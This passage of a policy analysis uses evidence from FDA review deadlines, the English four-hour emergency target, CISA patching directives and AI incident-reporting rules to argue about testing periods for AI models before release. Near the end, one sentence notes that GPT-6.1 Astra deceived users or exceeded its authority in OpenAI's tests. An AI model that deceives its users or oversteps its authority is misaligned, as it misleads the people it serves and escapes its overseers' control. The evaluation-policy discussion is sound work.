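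The draft would give developers far more protection than they have now. It would have required the Commerce Department to explain its evidence to a judge before cutting off foreign access to Claude Fable 5 in June, and the software flaws the model had identified would probably not have met the threshold. Anthropic therefore has an obvious interest in the proposal. A fair procedure is still worth having because it would also let other companies learn from each decision what counts as too dangerous.

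A short testing window gives a judge less evidence to weigh. The terms Baker Botts describes include no minimum testing period and no temporary hold while tests continue. If the evaluators ran out of time, the department would probably fail to prove its case and the release would go ahead. A developer that feared the findings would therefore gain by offering less time, as it would under the maximum period in the June order. Congress could address this by letting the judge order a short hold, without proof that the model was dangerous, whenever a developer had given evaluators less time than the law required.

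The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Depending on the final wording, it could override the duty to follow a published framework. That duty is currently the only way an American state can enforce a promise about testing time. If Congress passed such a bill in 2027, it might also override Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit began.

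## Drug review at the US Food and Drug Administration: what deadlines do to reviewers

The rules on AI testing are too recent to show how deadlines affect the people who work under them, but drug review has a much longer record. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can market it widely, and since the 1990s it has aimed to finish most reviews by a set date. Researchers have compared the timing of hundreds of approvals with the drugs' later safety records. They found that approvals bunch just before the deadline and that the drugs approved then have more safety problems. FDA officials have disputed the link with safety.

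### How the review clock works

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 lets the FDA collect fees from drug companies to help pay for reviews. In return, the agency commits to review times that it negotiates with the industry. Congress renews the arrangement every five years, and the current version expires on 30 September 2027, according to *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026), a history by the industry group BIO.

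The FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* sets out the current targets. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the FDA aims to act on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six. Priority review is for drugs that would be a significant improvement on existing treatments. The review period starts 60 days after the application arrives, which gives the FDA time to check that it is complete. If a company applies on 4 January 2027, the review period starts on 5 March, and the target date is 5 January 2028 for a standard review or 5 September 2027 for a priority one.

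The FDA can refuse to start reviewing an incomplete application. If the company submits a major amendment during the review, such as a new safety study, the agency may extend the date by three months, but only once in each round of review. In the standard case above, the new date would be 5 April 2028.

The ten months are a target for the reviewers. If they pass without a decision, the company still can't sell the drug until it is approved. The trade publication Pink Sheet described this accurately in the headline *Missed Review Deadlines Are Reminder That On-Time Approvals Are A Goal, Not A Guarantee*.

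The FDA can act on an application without approving it, by sending a "complete response letter" that explains why it can't approve the application in its present form. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 gives preliminary figures for applications filed the year before. The agency had approved 76% of the priority applications and 68% of the standard ones in the first round of review.

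KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* noted in 2008 that no law required the FDA to meet its dates, but the agency had a strong financial reason to try. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) points out that missing the targets could have cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees, which it used to pay staff. Every renewal of the act has linked the fees to performance goals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*. If the FDA often missed its targets, it would have to negotiate the next agreement with the companies it had kept waiting.

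The FDA also reports each year on whether it met its review goals. It met all ten for applications received in fiscal year 2024, and by the end of September 2025 it was meeting eight of the ten for applications received in fiscal year 2025. The report leaves out the monitoring of drugs after approval because the goals don't cover it. Congress can see from the report how many reviews finished on time, but not how many of the approved drugs later proved dangerous.

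### Measuring the rush before a deadline

Bunching is an excess of decisions just before a deadline, compared with the number that would otherwise fall in that period. A simple measure is

*B* = (*O* − *E*) ÷ *E*,

where *O* is the number of decisions observed in the period before the deadline and *E* is the number expected.

Suppose reviewers have a ten-month deadline and approve 50 drugs in the tenth month of review, although older records suggest they would normally approve 20. *B* is then (50 − 20) ÷ 20 = 1.5, or 150% more approvals than expected. If they approve only eight drugs in the eleventh month, when the expected number is also 20, *B* is −0.6. An excess before the deadline and a shortage after it suggest that reviewers brought decisions forward, while an excess alone could have other causes.

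The difficult part is estimating *E*. Researchers can use neighbouring months, or the same month of review before the deadline existed. They also have to account for approved drugs leaving the queue, which leaves fewer to be approved later.

Carpenter and colleagues dealt with this by estimating, for each month of review, the approval rate among drugs not yet approved. They used 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008, and adjusted for the agency's staffing and the year of application. The table gives some of their estimates for standard drugs, as multiples of a baseline rate. The deadline for these drugs was 12 months when the system began, and after 1997 it was ten months.

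| Month of review | No deadline (before 1993) | 12-month deadline | 10-month deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 14 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

When the deadline moved from month 12 to month 10, the peak in approvals moved with it. A change in the drugs is unlikely to have caused this, so the deadline almost certainly affected when the FDA made its decisions.

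Priority drugs, which had a six-month deadline, showed a similar peak. The approval rate in the sixth month was about eight times the rate in the fourth. If we use the fourth month's rate as the expected rate, *B* is about 7.2. The drop after the deadline was less clear. Priority approvals were still frequent in the seventh and ninth months, and for standard drugs the drop after the ten-month deadline was not statistically significant.

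### Safety problems after approval

Drugs that the FDA approved shortly before its deadline had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times, according to a 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. This suggests that reviewers who bunched approvals before the deadline were doing more than finishing routine paperwork sooner.

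Three FDA officials, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, challenged the study in the same journal that year, and its authors published a correction. The best test of what survived is the 2012 article, which Carpenter wrote with different co-authors and which covers a longer period. For the safety analysis, they used 337 new drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with all the others, and adjusted for the disease, the year of application, priority status, the number of existing treatments and the company's experience. They found that drugs approved just before the deadline had:

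- 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a new black-box warning, a prominent safety warning on the label;
- 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons;
- about 70% more safety alerts, in a smaller sample of 247 drugs approved since 1996;
- 1.5 times the odds of having a dosage form discontinued, a difference that was not statistically significant.

An odds ratio of 6.9 means that withdrawal is less than 6.9 times as likely, though the two figures are close when withdrawals are rare. If companies had to withdraw 2 in every 100 drugs approved at other times, they would have to withdraw about 12 in every 100 approved just before the deadline.

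The size of the effect is very uncertain because few drugs are withdrawn. The standard errors in the article imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals and 1.2 to 8.7 for black-box warnings. The evidence that drugs approved before the deadline had more problems is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how many more they had.

The dispute continued after 2012, with Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli criticising the second analysis too in *Time Enough for Safety*. In 2017 the same three and two co-authors looked for pre-approval signs that a drug would later need a boxed warning or be withdrawn, and found no evidence that shorter reviews led to more safety problems. But a review can be short without being rushed at the end, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of deadlines. Nardinelli and Lanthier knew the FDA's records well, but they were also defending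 their own agency's decisions.

### Do harder cases simply take longer?

The drugs themselves, rather than the deadline, may explain the safety problems. A drug with confusing trial results takes longer to review, so its approval is more likely to fall close to the deadline. Such a drug is also more likely to have safety problems later.

Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by matching drugs approved just before the deadline with similar drugs approved at other times. Matching reduces the problem but can't remove it, because reviewers may notice difficulties that don't appear in a database. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such hidden differences.

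They also compared drugs approved just before the deadline with drugs that had reached the same stage of review before the deadlines existed. The safety records of the two groups differed in a way that supported the main finding. The records should have been similar if slow reviews were merely a sign of difficult drugs. This evidence is useful, but the two groups come from different decades, and detection of safety problems improved in between.

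Drugs approved shortly after the deadline would be another useful comparison. These drugs took even longer to review, so if difficulty were the whole explanation, they should have had at least as many problems. The main estimates in the 2012 article don't isolate them, because the comparison group combines early and late approvals.

A better way to separate haste from difficulty is to use a deadline that falls at a different stage of each review, such as the end of the calendar year. A December approval may come early in one drug's review and late in another's.

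### The December rush

In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) studied 3,312 American applications approved between 1980 and 2016, and 4,871 approvals in Europe, China, Japan and South Korea up to 2014. They found that regulators approved far more drugs in December than in other months, although they knew of no country that formally judges its regulators by their output for the calendar year.

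In the United States, 15.1% of approvals came in December, compared with an average of 7.7% for each other month. If that average is the expected share, *B* is about 0.95, so December had nearly twice the expected number of approvals. In the other countries, December's share was 21.1% and *B* was about 1.9.

Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before holidays. The FDA approved more drugs than usual in the week before Thanksgiving, while regulators elsewhere did not. Approvals rose before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries but not in the United States or Europe. These differences make it unlikely that the surges were caused by something all regulators shared, such as the timing of scientific conferences.

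The researchers then counted reports of harm among patients who had taken the drugs. After adjusting for disease and year of approval, they found about 20% more reports for drugs approved in December, in both the United States and the European Union. This result was only weakly significant in the United States but more strongly significant in Europe. Drugs approved in the last part of a month had about 24% more reports in the United States and 8% more in Europe, though the European result was weakly significant.

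Cohen and colleagues also tested whether these were simply harder cases:

- The drugs approved in December had not spent unusually long under review, so the agencies didn't seem to be saving their most difficult cases for the end of the year.
- They were no more novel than other drugs, either in their chemistry or in the part of the body's machinery they acted on.
- Companies didn't appear to be timing risky applications for a lenient December review. American drugs that were due for a decision in December, judging by their application dates, had no more reports of harm than others.

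The last result is especially helpful because it separates drugs that were due in December from drugs that were approved then, and only approval in December was associated with more harm.

Reports of suspected side effects are an imperfect measure of harm. Doctors, patients and companies don't report every suspected side effect, and a report doesn't prove that the drug caused it. Drugs also get more reports when more people take them. The American results held after the researchers adjusted for the size of each drug's market, but they could not adjust the European results in the same way.

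The paper estimates that rushed reviews caused at least 1,400 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. It assumes 77 December approvals a year and about 1,200 reports of harm for a typical drug. A 20% increase in those reports adds about 18,500, and 7.6% of American reports involve a death. Other assumptions gave figures of up to 9,000 deaths. These estimates are rough because they treat the extra reported deaths as caused by the rush and leave out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. If regulators are generally too cautious, faster reviews could prevent more deaths than they cause, but that would be a reason to relax the standard all year, not just in December.

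### When a target becomes a quota

The drug studies give some of the best evidence that a target for finishing on time can become a quota, in line with Goodhart's law. A drug that has missed its date can no longer count towards the FDA's 90% goal, so Carpenter and colleagues argue that the agency then has much less reason to hurry. If reviewers were concerned only with patients, they would have as much reason to hurry after the date as before it, because patients still need the drug.

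Deadlines seem to do the most harm to work at the end of the review. In 2003 the federal health department's inspector general surveyed FDA staff, some of whom worried that deadlines made the agency "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". The label tells doctors about doses, side effects and which patients shouldn't take the drug, so a rushed review can make a drug more dangerous even if the FDA would still have approved it with more time.

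Deadlines may also have reduced consultation with outside experts. Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA was less likely to take a drug to an advisory committee after deadlines were introduced. Drugs approved just before the deadline also seemed less likely than other drugs to go to a committee, but that result was statistically significant in only one of their two models.

The December rush suggests that an organisation can have an informal quota without a written target. Cohen and colleagues found that December was busier in years when regulators had approved fewer drugs in the earlier months. They suggest that regulators want to finish pending work or feel pressure to raise a low total. An approval is visible at once and pleases the company and many patients, while regulators get little credit for a refusal because nobody can observe the harm it prevented. When December's share of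 the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher, each American drug approved that month had about 10% more reports of harm.

None of this means that the FDA should work without deadlines. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to a Wall Street Journal report that KFF Health News summarised. The fees also paid for more reviewers, and the FDA maintains that it reviews drugs faster without lowering its standards. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the overall benefits may have outweighed the harm.

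### Later changes to the clock

The FDA began to follow its review dates less strictly in early 2008. The 2012 renewal then added the two-month filing period to the deadlines for new kinds of drugs. Reviewers now have 12 months from receipt for a standard application for these drugs and eight for a priority one, according to Citeline's *User Fee Goal Dates*. They still have ten and six months for other applications, such as those for a new use of an existing drug.

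The current procedures also move some of the work earlier in the review. The FDA gives the company an update around the middle and holds another meeting towards the end. For a standard review, it plans to hold any advisory committee meeting at least two months before the target date. In the example above, the committee would have to meet by 5 November 2027, which would leave the FDA time to use its advice. These changes address the weaknesses that the inspector general's survey found. But all the drugs in the 2012 safety analysis went through the older system, so its estimates may not apply to reviews today.

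Two recent counts differ on how often the FDA is late. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* (2025) describes an RBC Capital Markets analysis in which the FDA missed 11% of its deadlines in the third quarter of 2025, up from an average of 4%. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* reports a more favourable count by Endpoints News, in which only two of the 53 new drugs approved in 2025 had taken more than 12 months after the FDA accepted the application. Both counts can be right, because the second includes only approved drugs and so leaves out overdue drugs that are still waiting for a decision.

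The FDA is also trying much shorter reviews. In June 2025 it announced a voucher programme that aims to cut the review of selected drugs to one or two months after the final application, partly by having experts review each drug as a team. It is too early to tell from the drugs' safety records what effect this has. For fiscal years 2028 to 2032, the agency has proposed new goals that again emphasise timely review, according to HMP Global Learning Network (2026).

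### What applies to AI testing

The biggest difference from AI testing is that the FDA can refuse approval, whereas METR and UK AISI can't hold back a model. An FDA reviewer who runs out of time can recommend sending the application back or let the date pass, and the drug stays off the market either way. Even so, the FDA appears to have made worse decisions near its deadlines, so there is little reason to think that AI evaluators, who have less power, would withstand the same pressure.

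Drug reviewers also have most of the evidence when they start. Human trials typically take five to ten years, and the company must include the full reports of its main trials in its application. A shorter FDA deadline would leave less time to check this evidence, question the company and write the label, but the trials would be the same. An AI evaluator usually has to produce the evidence during the testing window, so a shorter window can mean that some tests are never run. The length of a drug review is therefore a poor guide to how many days AI evaluators need.

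The effects on people are more likely to carry over to AI evaluation. AI evaluators also leave some of their most important work until the end, such as reading failed runs and deciding how to describe the risks. A launch event or a holiday could affect them much as December affects drug regulators, even if it isn't a formal deadline. Evaluators can leave time for this work by setting an earlier date for finishing the main tests, as the FDA does with its advisory committees.

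Two of the FDA's rules would also suit AI testing. An evaluator's clock could start only once the developer has supplied a working model and the necessary documents, as the FDA's starts only after the filing period. A major change to the model could extend the deadline by a fixed number of days, as a major amendment does in drug review. METR would have benefited from such a rule when OpenAI reported a bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two days before METR sent its preliminary report.

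Researchers could eventually study deadlines for AI evaluations in the same way as the FDA's. To see whether models with rushed evaluations had more serious faults, they would need the dates when evaluators had access to each model, its planned and actual launch dates, and a record of serious faults found after its release. A single developer releases too few models a year for this comparison, so researchers would have to combine data from several companies, most of which don't publish these dates.

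## Emergency departments, software patches and incident reports: deadlines where delay does harm

Deadlines appear to have made some drug reviews worse. In English hospitals, a deadline that distorted doctors' decisions also seems to have saved lives, because people in an emergency department can get sicker while they wait. Governments set short deadlines for similar reasons when hackers are already exploiting a software flaw or when an AI model contributes to a serious accident.

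### Four hours in an English emergency department

From 2004, hospitals in England had to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government later lowered the share to 95%. A department with 300 patients a day could let six stay longer than four hours under the original rule and 15 under the later one.

The target was a key factor in how officials judged a hospital, according to *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Managers could lose their jobs over poor compliance, and hospitals faced a financial penalty for missing the target.

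Departures from emergency departments bunched just before the four-hour target, much as drug approvals bunched before the FDA's deadlines. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used this spike to estimate the target's effects. The target cut affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital, and mortality fell by 14%.

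That 14% is a share of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred. If 50 in every 1,000 affected patients would have died without the target, 43 would have died with it.

Gruber and colleagues compared patients with more and less severe conditions, and hospitals with more and less crowding, to find out whether patients benefited from the shorter wait or from the extra treatment. In their summary for VoxEU, an economics website, they report that deaths fell most in the groups whose waits fell most, while groups with larger increases in admissions did not have larger falls in deaths. They say this comparison doesn't prove cause and effect, so the evidence that the target reduced deaths is stronger than the evidence for how it did so. Even the main estimate depends on a good guess about what would have happened without a target, because hospitals weren't randomly assigned to it.

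HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* describes a separate study that also linked long waits to harm, using data on more than five million patients treated in England between 2016 and 2018. There was one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arrival, or about 12 per 1,000. Patients who wait that long may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure, but the result makes it more plausible that waiting itself is dangerous.

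Critics of the target can point to the same data. An unnecessary admission takes up a bed and exposes the patient to the risks of a hospital stay. Moving a patient to a ward also stops the clock, even if the patient then waits there for treatment. And hospitals have less reason to hurry once a patient has stayed past four hours, just as regulators do once a drug has missed its review date. A second limit, at eight hours for example, would give hospitals a reason to keep moving these patients.

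Hospitals have since fallen well short of 95%. For 2025–26, NHS England asked them to reach at least 78% by March 2026, which would let 66 of the 300 patients in the example stay longer than four hours.

Gruber and colleagues conclude that the target was worth having despite the distortion. One reason may be that doctors still had a cautious option when time was nearly up. A doctor who can't decide whether a patient is well enough to go home can admit the patient, and other staff will continue the examination on the ward. The rise in admissions suggests that doctors often did this.

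### Patching deadlines for federal agencies

Software companies fix flaws by issuing patches, and attackers look for systems whose owners haven't installed them. In November 2021 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a binding operational directive, *BOD 22-01*, which set deadlines for American civilian agencies to fix flaws that attackers were known to use. Its text covers all five parts of a deadline.

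The deadline was counted from the day CISA added a flaw to its public catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA listed a flaw only if it had reliable evidence of attacks and a clear remedy existed, such as a patch, so agencies didn't lose time waiting for a fix. Agencies had two weeks to apply the remedy, or six months if the flaw's identification number was from before 2021. CISA could change these periods if the risk was grave.

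If an agency couldn't fix a system by the deadline, it had to remove the system from its network. CISA granted no waivers, though it offered to discuss difficult cases. This requirement to remove unfixed systems is much stricter than anything in the American rules on AI testing.

Agencies reported their progress through a shared federal dashboard, and CISA sent a yearly status report to senior officials. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the directive set no penalty for agencies that missed the dates. Agencies still had to show their record to CISA, which wrote the directive. No AI developer in the United States has to make a similar report on how much testing time its evaluators get.

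The figures that CISA published with the directive show why speed matters. Attackers had used fewer than 4% of all known flaws. Of those they did use, they exploited 42% on the day the flaw became public, half within two days and three-quarters within 28 days. A two-week limit therefore came too late to prevent many first attacks, but it limited how long an agency stayed vulnerable to later ones.

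### From two weeks to three days

CISA replaced the directive on 10 June 2026 with BOD 26-04, partly because AI could shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attack, as CISA (2026) explained in its announcement. Under the new directive, the time limit depends on four facts:

- whether people can reach the system from outside the agency's network;
- whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue;
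- whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack;
- whether a successful attack gives partial or total control of the system.

If attackers can automatically exploit a catalogued flaw to take total control of a publicly reachable system, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in. The other limits are 14 days, 60 days and the next system upgrade, according to *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) by Tenable, which sells software for managing such flaws.

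Accounts differ on when the three-day limit applies. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that any three of the four risk factors are enough, while Tenable lists particular combinations, including any catalogued flaw that gives total control.

If CISA lists a flaw on Monday 1 March 2027, the three-day limit is 4 March; the old limit would have been 15 March. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, reports that under the accompanying guidance agencies should assess the problem within two hours of the listing, save evidence and install critical patches within 24 hours, and complete a report on any break-in within 72 hours. Because the limit depends partly on whether outsiders can reach a system, an agency can get more time by disconnecting the system from the internet, which reduces the danger.

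Longer limits for less urgent flaws make the short ones more realistic. CISA examined one large agency and found that about 1% of its flaws would fall under the three-day limit, while more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that CISA had chosen three days over 24 hours because it thought agencies could meet the three-day limit.

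Others doubt this. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and questions whether more than a hundred agencies can meet them. The law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and points out that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026) explains that the directive also puts less pressure on systems deeper inside a network than on those at its edge, because CISA believes that intruders who are already inside mostly use stolen passwords and badly configured systems.

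Agencies had until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new limits, and FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for federal use, gave its providers the same date for matching rules. CISA was already setting very short deadlines. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that CISA had given federal agencies until that Thursday to address exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

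Figures from outside government suggest how hard it will be to fix flaws within three days. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which CISA officials cited, found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix rose to 43 days. These figures don't measure compliance with CISA's deadlines, because they cover organisations generally and the deadlines bind only federal agencies.

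### How quickly developers must report AI incidents

AI developers face short deadlines of this kind after something goes wrong. The European Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all limit how long developers can take to report an incident to the authorities.

| Rule | Incident | Limit for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| European Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
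| European Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model | 5 days |
| European Code | A death | 10 days |
| European Code | Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| California, SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
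| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents in general | 72 hours |

The European limits seem to depend more on how much the authorities can still do than on how severe the harm is. A developer has five times as long to report a death as to report a disabled power grid. A failing grid or a stolen model can go on causing damage for days, and a quick warning may limit it. California's 24-hour rule follows the same logic, because it applies to danger that is still to come. The developer must then tell an authority that can act on the warning, such as the police, rather than only the state's Office of Emergency Services.

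SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, counted from when they discover it, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes the limit as 15 days from the incident. If an incident happens on 1 March and the developer discovers it on 20 March, the report is due on 4 April under the statute. Under the Assembly's description, it would have been due on 16 March, before the developer knew about the incident. The statute's version is the only workable one, but it gives a developer that monitors its models badly more time after an incident than one that watches them closely.

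Fast reports are often incomplete, so the European Code asks first for a short report, which a company can submit without claiming to know the cause. The developer then provides updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Missed reporting deadlines will be hard to detect, because a regulator that hasn't heard about an incident doesn't know that a report is late. California will publish some information about the incidents it does hear of. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the state's emergency office to send the legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, starting on 1 January 2027. The employees whom SB 53 protects as whistleblowers may be the best source on unreported incidents.

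### Which way delay does harm

In emergency care, software patching and incident reporting, the hazard exists before the time limit begins. The patient is already ill, attackers are already using the flaw, or the incident has already happened. Each day of delay adds harm, so a time limit protects the public even if it makes some of the work worse.

An unreleased model is different because the developer controls who has access to it. People without access can't misuse the model or be misled by it. Delaying release by a day therefore does the public little direct harm, and the extra testing may reveal a fault before anyone outside the company encounters it. A rule that ends testing after a maximum period, such as the 30 days in the American order of June 2026, mainly protects the launch date.

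The options when time runs out also differ. A doctor can admit the patient, and an agency can disconnect the system. Under a maximum evaluation period, the developer can take the riskier option and release the model. A release condition is more like the hospital's rule, because it keeps a model whose safety is in doubt inside the company.

The contrast is weaker for models that a company already uses internally, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Limiting how long staff can use an untested model would protect people in much the same way as a patching deadline.

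Evaluators need a minimum period to test a model before release. If somebody finds a serious fault after release, people are already exposed to it, so the developer should have a maximum period to repair the model or restrict access. That limit could follow the pattern of CISA's rule, with a short period for faults that attackers can exploit automatically and a longer one for a developer that has already switched off the dangerous feature.

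### A model that helps defenders

The hardest case for this argument is a model that would reduce an existing danger. If attackers are breaking into hospital systems through flaws that a new model could find and fix, each week of testing leaves those flaws open a week longer. OpenAI objected on these grounds when the government asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

When delay does harm, testing should continue only while another day of it is expected to prevent more harm than the delay causes. Suppose a new model would let defenders prevent two serious break-ins a day. In the first week, each day of testing has a 1% chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise allow 500 break-ins, so it prevents five on average and is worth the delay. By the fourth week, the chance has fallen to 0.2% and a day of testing prevents only one on average, so the developer should release the model. These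 numbers are invented, and real evaluators couldn't estimate them with much confidence.

The example shows that delay can do more harm than it prevents, but it doesn't support setting the same maximum testing period for every model. If the tests are still turning up new problems in the fourth week, the chance of finding another may still be 1%, and the model should stay in testing. The right time to stop depends on what evaluators are finding, which nobody knows when writing the rule.

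Developers can also partly avoid choosing between delaying release and cutting testing short by giving selected defenders early access while wider testing continues, much as OpenAI planned to extend access to GPT-6 Astra's hacking features in stages. But a partner can leak or misuse that access, and a small hospital is unlikely to be among the first partners.

Finding flaws sooner may also help less than it seems. If organisations take a median of 43 days to fix flaws that attackers are already using, many of them already have more patches than they have time to install. A model that finds hundreds more flaws could add to the backlog, while an attacker with the same model needs only one unfixed flaw. This objection is weaker if the model can also write, test and install patches, so evaluators should measure whether it helps defenders finish repairs as well as how many flaws it finds.

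### When a rival releases first

A developer may also argue that waiting is pointless because a rival has already released a similar model. This is partly right, because holding back one more model prevents less misuse if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. That weakens the case for a long test of the model's ability to give such help. It does little to weaken the case for testing the model's own behaviour, because testing a rival's model can't show whether this one deceives its users or exceeds its authority, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in OpenAI's tests.

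Waiting in this situation mostly harms the developer, which may lose customers and revenue. It also harms the public if those customers move to a less safe product, or if a careful company falls so far behind that it can no longer influence how others behave. Anthropic made this kind of argument when it dropped its general commitment to pause. But any company can say that its rivals are less careful, and one that wants to launch is badly placed to judge whether that's true.

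A rule could allow for such cases without setting a maximum for all of them. CISA kept its two-week limit as the default and reserved the power to change it in an emergency. Similarly, a minimum testing period could stand unless someone outside the company agreed to shorten it, after seeing evidence that delay would harm the public and not only the developer. That person would need to answer within a few days, because a real emergency can't wait a month.
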